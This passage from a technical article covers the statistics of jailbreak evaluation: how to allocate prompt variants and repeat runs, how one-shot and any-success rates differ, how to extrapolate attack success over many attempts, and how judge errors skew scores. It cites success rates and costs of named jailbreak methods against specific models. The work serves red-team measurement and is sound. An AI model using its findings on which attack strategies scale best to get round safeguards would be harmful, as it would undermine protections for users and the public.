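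Other measurements compare base requests instead of variants. Feng and colleagues describe the success probabilities of different harmful requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For this distribution, the share of the variance that lies between requests is

$$\frac{V}{V+W} = \frac{1}{\alpha + \beta + 1}.$$

They report that common attacks often have $\alpha$ below 1 and $\beta$ below 2, which puts the share above a quarter. The rest includes differences in wording between successive attempts as well as randomness. In a comparison of variants, those wording differences would be part of $V$.

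Larsen's study repeated identical prompts, but these were plain harmful requests with no adversarial technique. On average over the four models, 2.3% of the labels at temperature 0 and 5.8% at temperature 1.0 differed from the most common label for the same request. With five runs per request and only two outcomes, refusal or not, the estimate of $W$ cannot exceed that percentage. The models refused about 83% of the time overall, which gives a total variance of roughly 0.14. If refusal rates were similar at every temperature, differences between repeats accounted for at most about 17% of the variance at temperature 0 and 42% at temperature 1.0.

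Most of the variance in that experiment therefore came from differences between requests, even at the higher temperature. Variants of one technique that share a base request would probably differ less from each other than requests for copyrighted text differ from requests about self-harm. $V$ would then be smaller, and repeats could account for a larger share of the variance than in Larsen's test.

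## How many variants and how many repeats are needed?

The number of variants and repeats depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate how often a technique works, the tester needs many variants, because each new one adds information about the technique's range. To measure how reliably one prompt works, the tester has to repeat that prompt. To rank models, the tester has to give them all the same variants the same number of times, so that an unlucky choice of prompts affects them alike.

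### When variants cost nothing extra

Suppose a tester can afford $N$ runs and can get new variants for free. With $K$ runs of each variant there are $J = N/K$ variants, and the variance of the average score becomes

$$\frac{V}{J} + \frac{W}{JK} = \frac{KV + W}{N}.$$

Extra repeats only increase the numerator, so one run per variant is best whatever the values of $V$ and $W$. In the earlier example, where $V = 0.112$ and $W = 0.128$, 100 variants run once each give a standard error of 0.05. Fifty variants run twice each give 0.06, and five run twenty times each give 0.15.

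The calculation assumes a fair sample of variants, so a hundred near-copies generated by a language model do not count as a hundred variants.

### When a variant costs more than a run

Good variants take work. Someone has to write each one and check that it still carries out the technique, and perhaps have another person relabel it blind. Let a variant cost $c_v$ and a run, including the judge's verdict, cost $c_r$. A budget $B$ then pays for $J = B/(c_v + Kc_r)$ variants, and the variance of the average is

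$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V + \frac{W}{K}\right)(c_v + Kc_r) = \frac{1}{B}\left(Vc_v + Wc_r + KVc_r + \frac{Wc_v}{K}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $K$. One grows with $K$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{W}{V}\cdot\frac{c_v}{c_r}}.$$

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same formula for coding benchmarks, with problems in place of variants. If a variant in the example costs as much as fifty runs, the best $K$ is $\sqrt{1.14 \times 50}$, or about 8. A budget worth 1,000 runs could then buy any of these designs:

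| Runs per variant | Variants | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 17 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.092 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.107 |

Running each variant 3 to 20 times keeps the standard error within 7% of the lowest, while running each only once raises it to about 30% above the lowest.

Repeats can reduce the variance by at most a factor of $1 + W/V$, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. They measured it on 99 programming problems with 16 models, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. For the 14 models with comparable settings, the median ceiling under the main prompt was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and none of the 14 models' intervals by more than 23%. The gains were small because about 80% of the problems were either solved in all five runs or failed in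 all five.

In the five-variant example the ceiling is 2.14, and unlimited repeats would lower the standard error by 32%. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and tested each program automatically. If the model runs at a temperature of 1.0 and an inconsistent judge scores the attacks, $W$ may well be larger, in which case repeats would help more.

### Estimating the two variances with a pilot

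Testers rarely know $V$ and $W$ in advance, but they can estimate both with a pilot study that runs a random selection of variants at least twice each. A single run per variant is not enough to separate the two. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that ordinary tests have the same limit.

Subtracting the estimate of $W/K$ from the variance of the observed success rates matters most when there are few repeats. With two runs per variant, the uncorrected variance in the example would average 0.176, 57% above the true $V$.

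Even with the correction, a small pilot estimates the ceiling imprecisely. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to estimate the ceiling for the other half. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.27, which is large when the median ceiling is only 0.34 above its minimum of 1. With all five runs, the error was still 0.16 because the two halves contained different problems.

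The best number of repeats, $K$, grows only with the square root of $W/V$. If a pilot estimate of that ratio is off by a factor of four in the fifty-run example, the tester will use half or twice the best $K$, and the standard error will rise by about 3%.

The number of variants in the pilot matters more. If the variants' success rates follow a normal distribution, an estimate of $V$ from $n$ variants has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, even with unlimited repeats. That is 71% for five variants and 26% for thirty.

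#### Repeating only some of the variants

A tester can also build the pilot into the main study. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, point out that one run per task can be enough to get the right score but not to know how precise it is. For 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 outputs, their design ran every task once and a random 220 a second time, then calculated a confidence interval from the number of disagreements between the paired runs. In replays of recorded results, these intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

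Those intervals cover a fixed list of tasks and planned runs, so they do not measure uncertainty about new tasks. The sampling plan is still useful for estimating $V$ and $W$. With 100 variants, a tester could run all of them once and a random 25 again. Half the share of those 25 variants whose two runs give different results is an estimate of $W$. In the example, about six of the 25 would give different results, and the estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.04. Subtracting the estimate of $W$ from $\hat m(1-\hat m)$, where $\hat m$ is the success rate in the first 100 runs, gives an estimate of $V$.

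The tester must choose which variants to repeat before seeing any results, because rerunning only the successes to check that they were real biases the score downward. If a variant succeeds 30% of the time and the tester repeats it only after a success, it will average 0.65 over the two runs when the first succeeds and score 0 when the first fails. Its expected score is then $0.3 \times 0.65$, or 19.5%, rather than 30%.

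### Design studies

Many benchmarks put every base request into every variant, which adds further sources of variance. Messing handles these with a design study, a method from educational testing. After a pilot has estimated each source of variance, the tester divides each one by the number of things that a proposed design averages over. For one model, one judge and one temperature, with $Q$ requests, $J$ variants and $K$ repeats, a simplified version is

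$$\frac{A}{Q} + \frac{V}{J} + \frac{I}{QJ} + \frac{W}{QJK}.$$

$A$ is the variance between requests, and $V$ is now the variance between variants after averaging over requests. $I$ is the variance from particular pairings of requests and variants, such as a story that works unusually well for one request. With 100 requests and five variants, the last term is already $W/500$ at one run each, so repeats can remove almost no further variance.

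Messing compared three ways to use the same number of calls on 200 questions from the MMLU exam. The first was to ask each question three times with the same prompt, and the second was to ask as many questions as possible once. The third was to follow the design study's recommendation to add questions until none were left and then add prompts. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the recommendation, whatever the number of calls.

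With larger budgets, the guided design also had about half the error of asking each question once. Part of that advantage arose because the single-run strategy had already asked all 200 questions in the exam, so a larger budget could not reduce its error further. The result is therefore most relevant to benchmarks with a fixed set of requests, where only new wordings can be added.

In the safety test, Messing varied the judges and their prompts. Using three prompts and three judges without repeats lowered the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many verdicts as the original setup. Using five prompts and eight repeats of the judges' verdicts (not of the attacks) lowered it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many verdicts as the original.

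For a pilot, Messing recommends at least 30 items, three prompt variants and five repeats, which takes about 450 calls. In simulations, three variants kept the average bias in the estimated prompt variance below 4%. But a single estimate from three variants can be far off, with a relative standard error of about 100% by the formula above. A pilot for an adversarial technique should therefore use more variants and fewer repeats, especially if the main goal is to study the variants.

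### How many repeats does one prompt need?

A company may want to know how often one circulating jailbreak works on its model. If it runs the prompt $K$ times, the standard error of the measured success rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is the prompt's success probability. When $p$ is near 50%, about 96 runs give a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points, and 24 runs give a margin of 20 points.

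Classifying the prompt by its most common result takes fewer runs. Larsen compared small samples as well as single runs with the majority label, and aimed for agreement above 97%. The recommendations are:

| Setting | Recommended runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 98.7% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 3 | 97.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | More than 3 | 96.0% with three |
| Temperature 1.0 | More than 3 | 94.8% with three |
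| All four temperatures pooled | 10 | 97.8% |

The reference at each single temperature came from only five runs. A sample of all five would match it by definition, so the study cannot show whether five runs are enough at higher temperatures. The figures also come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused most requests every time. Agreement is much lower for prompts with mixed results. For example, if a prompt succeeds in 40% of runs, a majority vote over five runs will wrongly classify it as a success about 32% of the time.

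These recommendations do not apply to measuring a technique's success rate. Suppose that every variant of a technique succeeds in 30% of runs. Running each variant once gives an average of 30%, apart from sampling error. Taking the majority verdict of three runs per variant lowers the expected rate to 22%, and with very many runs it falls to zero, because every variant fails in most of its runs. A tester who has repeats should therefore average them.

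Repeating every prompt the same number of times can be wasteful when each prompt needs its own estimate. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes a way to give more of a fixed budget to the cases whose scores vary most, to reduce the largest error. It concerns scores from model judges, but the same reasoning applies to attacks, where a prompt with a success rate near 50% needs more runs than one that almost always fails.

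### Designs for ranking models

If every model gets the same variants, a prompt that is unusually strong against all of them has little effect on their order. The comparison between two models depends on how much the gap between them changes from variant to variant. In the formula for $K$, the variance of that gap replaces $V$, and the sum of the two models' within-variant variances replaces $W$. When the same prompts tend to work on both models, the gap varies little, so more repeats are worthwhile if variants are expensive.

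Attacks, like models, have to be compared under the same design. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Adding prompts cannot correct a judge's bias towards one model's style, because the bias affects every prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges reduces this kind of error.

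A small set of prompts may be enough to identify the worst model but not the best. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt, then recalculated the ranking with resampled sets of prompts. The last-placed model kept its position in 99% of the resamples, but the top two each kept theirs in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%.

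### Are five variants enough?

Five variants per technique, the number in *Are You Human?*, is a common choice, but the resulting rate is very uncertain. Suppose that each variant runs once on one model and two succeed. The 95% Wilson interval contains every rate $m$ for which the observed share $\hat m$ is within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat m - m| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

With $\hat m = 0.4$ and $n = 5$, the interval runs from 12% to 77%. The technique could fail nearly nine times in ten or succeed more than three times in four. The interval narrows slowly as the tester adds variants:

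| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 12–77% |
| 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
| 20 of 50 | 28–54% |
| 40 of 100 | 31–50% |

These intervals assume that the variants are independent draws from the pool of possible prompts. If the variants all reflect one author's style, the true uncertainty is larger.

The last row would be wrong for five variants run twenty times each, even though the number of runs is the same. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake in their coding data, where treating all the runs as independent made the median interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems in the test.

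Someone who runs an existing benchmark usually can't add variants. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) therefore treats the prompts as fixed and examines how the error falls with more repeats. Evaluators already repeat small tests more often. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late 2025 ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times and a test with over 12,000 questions once. Repeating the small test gives a precise score for those 30 questions, but much weaker evidence of how a model would do on other questions of the same kind.

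With five variants of a technique, repeats soon stop helping. In the example, adding five more variants and running each of the ten once would give a standard error of 0.155, almost as low as with unlimited repeats of the first five.

Five variants per technique are more useful when averaged with those of other techniques. The role-play tactic in *Are You Human?* has eight techniques and forty prompts. If each technique had the same $V$ and $W$ as the example, one run of every prompt would estimate the average of those eight techniques with a standard error of 0.08, and the average of all 165 implicit challenges with a standard error of 0.04. The same design can therefore support a claim about a tactic or the whole benchmark, but it leaves the ranking of individual techniques largely uncertain.

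## Which success rate is being reported?

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different calculations, so two teams with the same prompts and verdicts can publish different numbers. The standard errors in the previous section apply to the average result of single runs. Many jailbreak studies instead report the share of base requests for which at least one of many attempts succeeded, which can be far higher.

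### One run or any of several

The one-shot rate is the chance that a single run succeeds. For one prompt it is simply the success probability $p$. The any-success rate is the chance that at least one of $K$ runs succeeds. If the runs are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the any-success rate is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A prompt that works on average once in a hundred runs has a one-shot rate of 1%, but its any-success rate, the chance that at least one run works, is 60% over 90 runs and 98% over 400.

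With several prompts, the result also depends on when the tester takes the average. The five variants from the earlier example give these rates:

| Variant | One-shot rate | Any-success rate over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Putting the average one-shot rate of 0.4 into the formula gives $1-0.6^5$, or 0.92, which is too high because extra runs do not help all variants equally. The strongest variant usually succeeds on its first run, so its other four runs add little, while the two weakest variants still fail more often than not after five runs. The curve $1-(1-p)^K$ flattens as $p$ rises, so the average of the variants' $K$-run success rates is never higher than the rate calculated from their average $p$. The two are equal only if $K = 1$ or all the variants have the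 same $p$.

The figure of 0.92 does answer a different question. It is the chance of at least one success when the tester picks a variant at random for each of the five runs. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula that covers both cases. If a tester draws $N$ variants at random and runs each of them $M$ times, the any-success rate for one base request is

$$1-\left(\overline{(1-p_j)^M}\right)^N,$$

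where the bar is an average over the pool of variants. One variant run five times gives 0.70, and five random draws run once each give 0.92. A tester who runs each of the five variants exactly once does better still. All five fail with probability $0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 0.02, which leaves a rate of 0.98.

A report on this technique could therefore truthfully give a success rate of 40%, 70%, 92% or 98%, or 90% if it included only the best variant. Chouldechova and colleagues list six definitions from the jailbreak literature and point out that even the more specific labels are unreliable. One study uses "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one attack can break, while another uses it for the success rate of the best single attack.

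### A best-of-392 score against a single answer

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which researchers should define before they measure it. The definition must specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, what the attacker may do and how several attempts are combined into one verdict. Two rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues liken other comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

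Their main example comes from an earlier study of Llama 2 13B, which reported success rates of 89% for the Generation Exploitation method and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation collected eight answers to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392 for the judge. GCG produced one answer per request. If a single answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%, so the number of answers alone could account for much of the gap, though this does not prove that GCG is just as good. They suggest that a fairer test would also count GCG's best result from 392 of the 500 candidate prompts it generates along the way.

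The experiment with 49 answers per request, described earlier, was their rerun of this study. For Llama 2 13B, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the any-success rate over 49 answers rose with the temperature, because requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Suppose a higher temperature changes one request's success probability from 0 to 0.05 and another's from 0.9 to 0.5. The average one-shot rate falls from 45% to 28%. But over 49 answers, the first request now has a 92% chance of at least one success and the second is still almost certain to succeed, so the any-success rate rises from 50% to 96%.

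For the smaller Llama 2 7B, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves did make a single answer more likely to succeed.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between jailbreaks and plain requests. Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but gave the baseline, the plain request, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of the same 160 requests 50 times without a jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for their best jailbreak on this model and less than 60% for most of the others.

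The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges. A temperature of 2.0 is also far higher than most people would use, and several current services do not let developers set it. Some of the requests were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, clearly comply with it in two, and be borderline in seven. The 83% is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the model was, but it is still a good reason to give the baseline as many attempts as the attack.

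*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a similar experiment at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running downloadable models. When Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 plain requests once, the success rate was zero according to all three judges. When it answered each request 100 times, the rate was 50% according to the judge with the most detailed criteria and higher according to the other two.

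The same researchers changed the number of attempts for two attacks on another small model, Vicuna-7B. At first, DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while a rewriting method got up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64%. When both got at most five answers, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting method's fell to 16%. The rewriting method also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

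### Predicting many attempts from a few

An attacker with an automated script can make thousands of attempts, but few testers can afford that many for every request. If a tester has recorded $n$ runs of a prompt, of which $c$ succeeded, the any-success rate for any $K$ up to $n$ comes straight from the data. It is the share of all possible sets of $K$ runs that contain at least one success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

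With one success in ten runs, this gives 50% for five runs. Putting the observed rate of 10% into $1-(1-p)^K$ gives only 41%, because the formula is not linear in $p$, so errors in the estimate of $p$ do not cancel out. Averaging first went wrong above for the same reason.

To estimate success rates beyond $n$ runs, the tester needs a model. The simplest is to use each request's observed success rate in the formula anyway. But a request with no successes in 100 attempts is then predicted never to succeed. Its true probability of success might be 0.1% per attempt, which would give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

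Feng and colleagues avoid this by using the Beta distribution described earlier to estimate how the success probabilities vary across all the requests. If the probabilities follow that distribution, the number of successes in $n$ attempts follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. They choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. The requests that succeeded a few times therefore help to estimate how many of those that never succeeded have a success probability just above zero.

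The next step is to average $(1-p)^N$ over the fitted distribution. This gives $U(N)$, the expected share of requests that still have no success after $N$ attempts:

$$U(N)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The any-success rate is $1-U(N)$. The version that usually worked best starts from the share observed after $n$ attempts and needs only $\alpha$:

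$$U(N)\approx U(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 25% of requests have no success after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.37, about 11% will have none after 1,000.

The risk grows faster when $\alpha$ is larger. Halving the share of requests without a success takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, which is twice as many when $\alpha = 1$ and 32 times as many when $\alpha = 0.2$. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small $\alpha$ means rapid growth, but their formula implies slow growth.

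They tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, making 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the any-success rate over 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the simple method.

Their data also show that an attack with a higher one-shot rate can succeed on fewer requests when both attacks get many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, suffixes written by a specially trained model had a one-shot rate of about 27%, compared with about 15% for random changes to the letters of the prompt, as estimated from the fitted distributions. By the fifteenth attempt the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes. The suffixes worked often on some requests and almost never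 on others, where further attempts helped little.

#### Do the assumptions hold?

A Beta distribution is a convenient choice, but language models' success probabilities need not follow one. In tests by Feng and colleagues, it fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, was borderline in one and failed in two. The poor fits were either borderline failures or had more requests with success rates near 0% or 100% than the distribution allows. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a similar misfit with a different set of attacks. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never, and the Beta distribution still fitted poorly when a separate group was added for requests that never succeed.

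That addition changes the long-run prediction. Under a plain Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the any-success rate approaches 100%. If a filter blocks every possible answer to some requests, the rate levels off below that. Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula for this case, but 100 failures in a row are not enough to tell whether a request's chance of success is zero or 0.01%. A forecast for 100,000 attempts would depend heavily on which of the two is assumed, and the data can barely test that assumption.

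The method also assumes that attempts are independent and that a request's success probability stays the same. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better than predicted, and one whose account gets suspended after fifty suspicious messages would do worse.

Biroli tested the prediction over a much longer range, from 100 attempts to 10,000, using two small Qwen models and 400 requests. The Beta method's estimate of the share of requests without a success was typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. Biroli's alternative, in which the logarithm of the success probability is roughly normally distributed, was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both. A Beta distribution puts more requests at extremely low probabilities, so it tends to predict too few successes. Feng and colleagues likewise observed that their remaining errors were mostly underestimates.

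The difference may matter little in practice. For the smaller Qwen model, the two predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when fewer than one request in 1,000 still had no success. Also, instead of changing the prompt's text, most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the model's numerical representation of it, which ordinary chatbot users cannot do. The Beta method is well supported for a tenfold extrapolation if the attacks resemble those that Feng and colleagues tested. For a hundredfold extrapolation, it would be wise to fit both distributions and report how far they disagree.

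### From success rates to the cost of an attack

A tester can also fix the success rate and estimate how much effort an attacker needs to reach it. Feng and colleagues invert their formula to predict how many attempts per request are needed for 95% of requests to succeed at least once. In three cases, their predictions from 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

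*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyber attacks. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components, built a toolkit to recombine them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. The estimates assume that the attacker has the same toolkit.

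For Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak in the cyber domain cost $24, and finding an attack that worked in every domain they tested cost $58. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with this method would probably cost more than $14,000. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit inferred from a failed search, whereas the others are the costs of attacks they found.

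This measure and an any-success rate can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose an attacker has 100 prompts, and each always works on a different one of 100 requests and never on the others. The any-success rate is 100%, because every request has a prompt that breaks it. But each prompt has a success rate of only 1%, so none is close to being a universal jailbreak. The leaderboard would therefore list the model as secure, even though the any-success rate would suggest it had no protection.

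The better measure depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a model's help over weeks with a complicated project needs a method that works reliably on new questions, which is what FAR.AI looks for. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer can keep trying until something works, so the any-success rate is a closer estimate of their chances.

A cost in dollars also depends on the attacker's tools and skill. FAR.AI's headline figures are for a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. If the estimate includes query fees, a more expensive model would look more secure than a cheaper one with the same weaknesses. Still, accounting choices are unlikely to explain a gap between $58 and more than $14,000.

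### Which results count for how much?

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as success, an overall score depends on how the prompts are weighted. *Are You Human?* (Gressel et al.) reports headline rates of 22.9% for its 165 implicit challenges and 78.4% for its 45 explicit ones. These average about 35% if every prompt counts equally and about 51% if each class counts equally. The lower figure depends on how many prompts the researchers happened to write for each class. If the counts were reversed, the same rates would average 67%.

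Weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that two models have the following results on this benchmark:

| | Implicit challenges (165) | Explicit challenges (45) | Equal weight per prompt | Equal weight per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 90% | 27% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 34% | 40% |

Model A is harder to expose if prompts count equally and easier to expose if classes do.

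The same thing happens when a benchmark averages techniques into tactics. *Are You Human?* has eight techniques under the role-play tactic and one under few-shot prompting. If each role-play technique succeeded 10% of the time and the few-shot technique 60%, the average would be 16% over the nine techniques but 35% over the two tactics. How a benchmark divides its techniques therefore affects its scores as well as its labels. If Gressel and colleagues had treated Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Hmong as one technique instead of three, the same prompts and answers would count for much less in an average over techniques.

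Stopping rules also give some requests more weight than others, in a way that is easier to miss. Many testers move on to the next request as soon as an attack succeeds. Suppose that one request succeeds on the first attempt and a second fails ten times. The success rate is 50% per request but 9% per attempt, because the second request accounts for ten of the eleven attempts.

The right weights depend on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot will misbehave should weight requests by how often real users make them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons between hazards are sound when the requests reflect real use. In most benchmarks, someone wrote a list of requests for each hazard without checking that the lists were equally difficult, so a higher rate for one hazard may only mean that its requests were easier to answer. Without a target population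 of real requests, it is safest to publish the rate for each technique and state the weights behind any overall figure.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these rates depend on a judge's verdicts. Let $a$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected score is then

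$$\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores from the same judge. In their example, half of the attacks on each model truly succeed and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the expected scores are 0.60 for one model and 0.46 for the other. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes. For the second model, it recognises 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures. Many studies report only the judge's overall accuracy, which doesn't show this difference.

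In an earlier study, the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. A rule-based judge gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it 64% and 36%.

Comparisons between techniques have the same weakness. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks in rarely used languages succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to a language model that also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. These attacks ranked first of eight techniques under the first judge and last under the second. Of the 50 answers the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help with the request.

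If a tester knows both error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\text{score}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.5 for both models. But the tester needs separate error rates for every model and technique in the comparison, so people must label a sample of answers from each. The correction also magnifies random error. If TPR and FPR differ by 0.6, the standard error of the corrected rate is at least 1.7 times that of the raw score.

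False positives distort a reported success rate most when real successes are rare. Biroli had two judge models label the same answers, and one flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe while the other flagged 0.3%. Human readers then blindly checked flagged answers from one of the attacked models and found that only 14% of those flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second.

A judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. If its errors are independent and each request gets 50 attempts, the judge will report a success for 39.5% of requests even if no attack ever works. With 392 attempts, as in the Generation Exploitation study, the rate would be 98%. A real judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar answers, so the errors may accumulate more slowly.

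In the experiment with 100 answers to each plain request, the judge that looked for refusal phrases reported a success for all 50 requests, a trained classifier for 80% of them and the language model for 50%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the rate at roughly 42%, though without formal criteria.

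An any-success rate depends on the answers that look most like successes, which are also the ones most likely to have fooled the judge. A judge's accuracy on randomly chosen answers can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on these. People can check them without reading every answer, because one genuine success is enough to count a request as a success. In this experiment, a reader could have started with the top-scoring answer to each request, which would have meant reading 50 answers instead of 5,000. If that answer was nonsense, the reader would have to check the next one before recording a failure, since a lower-scoring answer might be a genuine success.

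## What do differences and zeros in the results show?

Suppose that jailbreak A succeeds in 65% of attempts and jailbreak B in 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues separate three claims that someone could make about such a result. The first is a description that A succeeded more often in this test, which is simply true. The second is an inference that A would also succeed more often on other requests, which needs a statistical test. The third is a judgement that A is the better attack, which also depends on whether the two rates measure the same thing. The methods in this section concern the inference, and they cannot make a best-of-392 score comparable to the score for a single answer.

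### Pairing and clustering

When two models receive the same prompts, a tester should compare them prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for all benchmarks. If $A$ and $B$ are the two models' results on one prompt, the difference between their average scores over $n$ independent prompts has the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}}.$$

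The covariance is positive when the same prompts tend to work on both models, as they usually do. Subtracting it removes the noise the models share.

Suppose a tester runs 210 prompts once on each of two models, and 40% succeed on one model and 32% on the other. If the tester treats the results as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is 9.1, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance. If the tester instead pairs the results by prompt and the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the margin to 7.1, which is smaller than the gap.

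That calculation still treats the 210 prompts as independent. If they are five variants each of 42 techniques, a model that resists one variant probably resists its siblings too. With $m$ prompts in each group and a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If the five paired differences for a technique have a correlation of even 0.1, the design effect is 1.4. The margin of error then rises to 8.4 points, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

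The correction can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error. Repeated runs of the same task also form groups. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, in which ignoring the grouping reduced the standard error from 7.3 points to 2.5.

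Runs in an adversarial benchmark can be grouped in several ways at once. Each run belongs to a variant and each variant to a technique, and one base request may appear under every technique. A common way to account for this grouping is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses this method, as does *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

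Five groups are too few for resampling to show how much a sixth might differ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Forty-two techniques with five variants each

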